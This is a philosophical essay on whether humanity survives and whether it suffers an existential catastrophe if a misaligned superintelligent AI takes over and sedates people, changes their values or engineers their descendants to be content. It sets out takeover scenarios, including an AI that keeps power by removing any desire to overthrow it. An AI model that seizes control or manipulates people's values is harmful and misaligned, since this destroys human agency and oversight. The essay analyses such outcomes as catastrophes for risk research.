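In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch patient who had to make the choice that the altered doctor never got. He was 62, and his stimulator relieved his Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. His doctors turned it off, which left him rational but bedridden, and asked him which he wanted. He chose to have it switched on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. He might not have liked the manic man he was planning for, but he seems to have thought of that man's future as his own.

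## Whether humanity has survived, and whether the outcome is a catastrophe

The Dutch patient could think about the manic man he would become and make plans for him. Nobody could do that for a child whom an AI has engineered to be content, because she has no former self to plan for her or to compare her with. Her grandparents may have died in old age with their minds untouched. If something has gone wrong, it has gone wrong for humanity as well as for particular people, and it is not obvious what humanity is.

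### What would have to continue

Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’* begins with the simplest answer: humanity consists of all living members of the species *Homo sapiens*, and it goes extinct when the last of them dies. People in the sedation and changed-values cases clearly belong to the species. Altered descendants probably would too if the AI had only bred them for contentment, since dogs can still interbreed with wolves despite selective breeding. An AI that changed the genome more extensively could produce creatures unable to have children with anyone alive today.

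Humanity could still die out in the bliss case. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the ones that die. People on a bliss loop have no reason to have children. Turchin and Denkenberger think that even voluntary wireheading could lower birth rates and contribute to a collapse of civilisation, which might eventually end in extinction. An AI could breed replacements, but if its goal covered only the people it started with, the species would end when the last of them died.

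Few people who study these questions think species membership is what matters. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) points out that our descendants might evolve or modify themselves until they could no longer interbreed with us, and that this could be very desirable. He suggests that permanently ruling out such a change might itself be a catastrophe. So an objection to the altered descendants has to be about more than their biology.

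If descent is the standard for survival, humanity can survive biological change, because each generation only has to come from the one before. Altered children born to unaltered parents would meet this standard. The corgi-like creatures in *AI 2027* are a doubtful case, because the AI killed everyone and kept only genomes and scans. But the standard seems too permissive, because it implies that the dinosaur species from which birds descended survived, even though we normally call those species extinct.

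Perhaps humanity survives only if human culture continues. Finneron-Burns discusses an example from the philosopher Johann Frick in which each generation starts from scratch, not knowing that the previous one existed. Frick thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, describes the human future as a vast shared project that includes science, art, the search for a more just society and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Adams cares about how the future grows out of the past as well as how pleasant it is.

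Much of Adams's project depends on people wanting things they don't yet have, such as a fairer society. Descendants bred to be content with what the AI provides might see nothing left to do, even if the AI taught them Shakespeare and algebra and they performed the plays beautifully. In that case, their culture would continue only because the AI kept it going.

Finneron-Burns also imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. People would still be *Homo sapiens*, but they could no longer use complex language, make art or do science. If this would end humanity, then humanity must be defined at least partly by what people can do. Such a definition would allow humanity to continue without any humans, if other beings had the right abilities. Ord similarly says, in a passage quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, that "humanity" should include any new moral agents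 we create. He says he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons.

The altered descendants might be brilliant, and might reason carefully about how to treat one another. But if the alteration works as the AI intended, they will never decide that the AI should stop running their world. Captives with unaltered minds also lack the power to choose their future, but they still have the capacity to choose. If the AI vanished, the captives would start arguing about what to do next, whereas the altered descendants might wait for it to come back. This difference seems the best reason for saying that humanity has ended in the case of the altered descendants but not in the case of the captives.

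A defender of the altered descendants could reply that nobody chooses their starting values. *Why a commitment to pluralism should limit how humanity is reengineered* observes that our roles, desires and capabilities are already engineered more than we typically appreciate. But the parents, schools, religions and advertisers that shape a child disagree with one another, which gives the child some room to reject any one of them. An AI that designed every child to one specification would remove that room.

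### Lost potential without extinction

We can call the outcome a catastrophe without settling whether humanity has survived. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or could "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted such outcomes into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, and "crunches" stop humanity from developing into something more advanced. In "whimpers", an advanced civilisation gradually loses what we value. In "shrieks", an advanced future arrives but is only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. One of his examples of a shriek is a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and pursues its faulty goals, as happens in the case of altered survivors.

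In 2013 Bostrom replaced these groups with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. The altered survivors fit best under flawed realization, in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Technological maturity means close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. "Dismally" means that the future contains only a small part of the value it could have had, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix it. One of his examples is a future with vast numbers of very happy minds but without some other crucial ingredient.

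Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. A superintelligent AI built on Earth meets that description. Read literally, the extinction clause might not apply even if the AI killed every human, although in 2002 Bostrom listed such an AI among the causes of extinction. Altered survival is an existential catastrophe under the clause about permanent and drastic loss of potential.

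In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gives three forms it could take: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Ord also distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants from those that a few people impose on the rest and those that most of the inhabitants want.

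In *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, Aird quotes Ord's examples of desired dystopias: a world that never recognises some form of injustice, one where a single fundamentalist religion prevails for ever, and one where people deliberately replace themselves with machines that turn out to be incapable of feeling. The altered survivors' world starts as an imposed dystopia, because the AI forces the change on people who would have refused it, and becomes a desired one, because afterwards everyone is glad. Aird notes that the people living in a desired dystopia may never recognise it as a catastrophe.

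These definitions require the harm to be permanent. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that even a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would not be an existential disaster, because humanity could eventually recover. So if an AI sedated everybody for ten years and then restored them, that would be monstrous but not an existential disaster in his sense.

### How much is lost

Whether the loss is drastic depends on what the outcome is compared with. Bostrom's most modest estimate of humanity's potential is a billion people living on Earth at any time for a billion years, or about ten million billion lives. An AI that kept eight billion contented people alive for the same period would exceed that estimate eightfold. If the outcome is still dismal by this standard, it must be because the lives are of poor quality.

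But Bostrom also estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10^34 years of biological human life. Eight billion people living for a billion years would have 8 × 10^18 years of life between them, less than a quadrillionth of that total. A utilitarian who adds up welfare across the universe would regard this as an almost total loss even if every contented life were perfect. A hedonist could therefore consider the outcome an existential catastrophe because there are too few happy people, and an objective-list theorist could agree because those people have little besides happiness.

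"Potential" is also hard to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers defining humanity's potential as the value of the best future still possible. Her counterexample is a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humans die out, but has a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so by this definition humanity has lost no potential. Greaves concludes that what matters is expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability.

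Suppose humanity's prospects were worth 100 before the AI took over, and a permanently altered population is worth 2. With a 1% chance of recovering everything, the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2, or 2.98. Humanity has lost about 97% of its expected value, even though the best possible future is still worth 100.

Greaves also considers defining potential as how well things would go if humanity acted in the best possible way. She rejects this because many existential catastrophes are catastrophes precisely because we don't expect people to act that way. Altered survivors show the problem. They might be able-bodied, intelligent and unconfined, and could perhaps rebuild a free civilisation if they all decided to, but the AI has made sure they will never want to.

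### When nobody wants to object

An AI could even let people vote on whether to restore ordinary human nature. Suppose it leaves everyone now alive unaltered, engineers only their children, and promises to reverse the change if a majority asks for this in a referendum held every fifty years. If the population stays the same size and everyone votes from 18 and lives to 80, the altered make up half the electorate after 49 years and would narrowly win the first referendum. By the second, everyone unaltered would have died. In the changed-values case, where the AI alters adults directly, the vote would be unanimous even if it were held the next day.

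The AI would not have to cheat or threaten anyone to stay in power. Human tyrants have always had subjects who want them gone, and each new generation brings people who have not yet learned to be afraid. Bostrom noted in 2013 that constant surveillance and "neurochemical manipulation" might make a regime impossible to overthrow, and in 2002 he gave *Brave New World* as an example of a world government that mind control could keep stable. Surveillance only suppresses dissent, so a regime that relies on it has to keep watching, while an AI that has removed the desire to dissent no longer needs to watch anyone.

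Some dissent might return by accident. If one child in a million were born with a fault in the engineered genes and grew up restless, a population of eight billion would include 8,000 such people. They could complain openly, but their neighbours would probably think they were ill and might, out of kindness, ask the AI to treat them.

We can only guess that the arrangement would last forever. Bostrom argues that the longer a civilisation stagnates, the more likely something is to disrupt it. The AI's goals might change, or it might meet a rival from elsewhere. But stagnant human societies have never had a superintelligence to maintain them. On Greaves's approach, a high probability of permanence is also enough for the outcome to count as a catastrophe.

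Permanence also matters because we may be wrong about what is valuable. Bostrom argues that our present understanding of value might be confused, so we should preserve and improve our ability to recognise it, and avoid corrupting our values. This gives even a committed hedonist a reason to object to the bliss case. If she is 80% sure that only pleasure matters, she allows a 20% chance that she is wrong, and people on a permanent bliss loop would never discover the mistake.

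### Compared with extinction

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of Going Extinct from the state of Being Extinct. According to equivalence views, one of which Torres holds, human extinction is bad only to the extent that the process causes suffering or cuts lives short. Further-loss views also count the loss of whatever humanity would have gone on to have or do. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

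If we extend the equivalence view to altered survival, the gentlest form of the altered-descendants case looks nearly harmless, since nobody suffers or dies early, but it may still wrong the parents. Torres cites Finneron-Burns's argument that a principle permitting extinction would be acceptable if it had no involuntary negative effects on the interests of current people. A couple who wanted to raise a child of their own, and had to raise one designed to suit an AI's preferences, could reasonably say that this harmed their interests.

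Further-loss theorists would disagree about this outcome. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of welfare, would prefer contented survivors to no survivors because their lives contain something good. But Torres also mentions philosophers who think extinction would be bad because it would leave humanity's great projects unfinished. Those projects might stop just as completely if the survivors no longer cared about them. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that humans matter because they can take moral responsibility for what they do, which makes them "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world". On his view, how bad the outcome is depends on whether the altered survivors can still take that responsibility.

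Contented survivors, unlike the dead, might also be rescued. Even a 1% chance of recovery is worth a great deal if a good future would be very valuable. Sedated people would also keep many ordinary goods, including their families and friends. Most people would think it better for a man to eat a calm dinner with his children than for the whole family to be dead.

The opposing argument is that altered survival is worse than extinction because the AI has displaced human agency while keeping human bodies alive. Finneron-Burns argues that people who value only humanity's highest achievements should not prefer the world of the reasoning virus to extinction, since both end those achievements. This shows that the two outcomes could be equally bad for such people, but not that survival is worse. Survival is worse only if the survivors' lives contain something bad enough to outweigh their contentment.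 Manipulation and the loss of liberty, which are among Parfit's examples of things that are bad for people, might be bad enough.

A woman alive today might prefer that her family line end rather than continue as an AI's pets, and that preference deserves respect. The same argument is harder to make for her descendants. Like the blind hens, they would not otherwise have existed, and nothing in their experience feels bad to them. So the loss of agency is a stronger reason to think altered survival is little better than extinction than to think it is worse. But survival could easily be worse than extinction if the AI botched the work and left people craving without enjoyment.

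Some utilitarians might welcome the outcome. Turchin and Denkenberger say that many utilitarian philosophers have written favourably about wireheading. They cite an article by J. Taylor that opens with a statement by the Dalai Lama. He says he would be the first patient for a safe electrode that freed him from negative emotions, as long as it did not impair intelligence or the critical mind. The bliss case would fail that condition. A strict hedonist wouldn't require the condition, and might object only that the AI stopped at one planet when it could have filled galaxies with pleasure. Someone who cared mainly about preventing suffering might not object even to that. Aird points out that, on a sufficiently suffering-focused view, any future that does not almost completely eradicate suffering might count as an existential catastrophe. On such a view, a sedated humanity could be preferable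 to the world as it is.

Even if altered survival is better than extinction, it is a poor reason to risk a takeover. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a friend about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might invent a cure that leaves the friend alive but paralysed from the neck down. Nobody would drink the poison because of that possibility, and Yudkowsky and Soares also think the cure almost certainly won't arrive.

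There is little evidence about what the public would think of this outcome. *The psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought that humanity should prevent its own extinction, but did not see extinction as uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed most people and allowed the rest to recover, though more of them did when asked to consider the long-term consequences. The paper concluded that people tend to focus on the immediate death and suffering. If so, people might worry too little about a future in which nobody dies but humanity never recovers. However, the survey did not ask about altered survivors, and hardly any of Inglis's participants wanted a future of constant bliss.

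### What the label changes

*Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* by Torres (2025) warns that different meanings of "human extinction" can lead to conflicting conclusions about which futures are best. They also affect forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a misaligned AI will take over, made up of a 14% chance that it kills everyone, a 3% chance that it alters everyone drastically and a 3% chance that it leaves people unaltered but permanently powerless. Her estimate of the chance that everyone dies should be 14%, or 17% under Greenblatt's broader definition of death. Her estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe should be 20% if she thinks permanent powerlessness would destroy most of humanity's potential.

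Experts do not always use these terms in the same way. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, leaves out dystopian scenarios and uses "existential risk" interchangeably with "extinction risk". This is sensible in a review of extinction, but a reader who assumed it covered every kind of existential catastrophe would overlook the altered survivors. Lists of global catastrophes could also omit them. Aird loosely defines a global catastrophe as one that causes, for example, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, but an AI could alter every child on Earth without causing either.

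The choice of label could also affect which safety research looks successful. Suppose developers find a way to make AIs slightly more attached to people, and the forecaster therefore moves five percentage points from "kills everyone" to "alters everyone". Her estimate of the chance that everyone dies falls from 14% to 9%, but her estimate of existential catastrophe stays at 20%. Bostrom recommends maximising the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe, and by that rule the developers have achieved nothing. Someone who thinks contented life is much better than none would say they had achieved a great deal.
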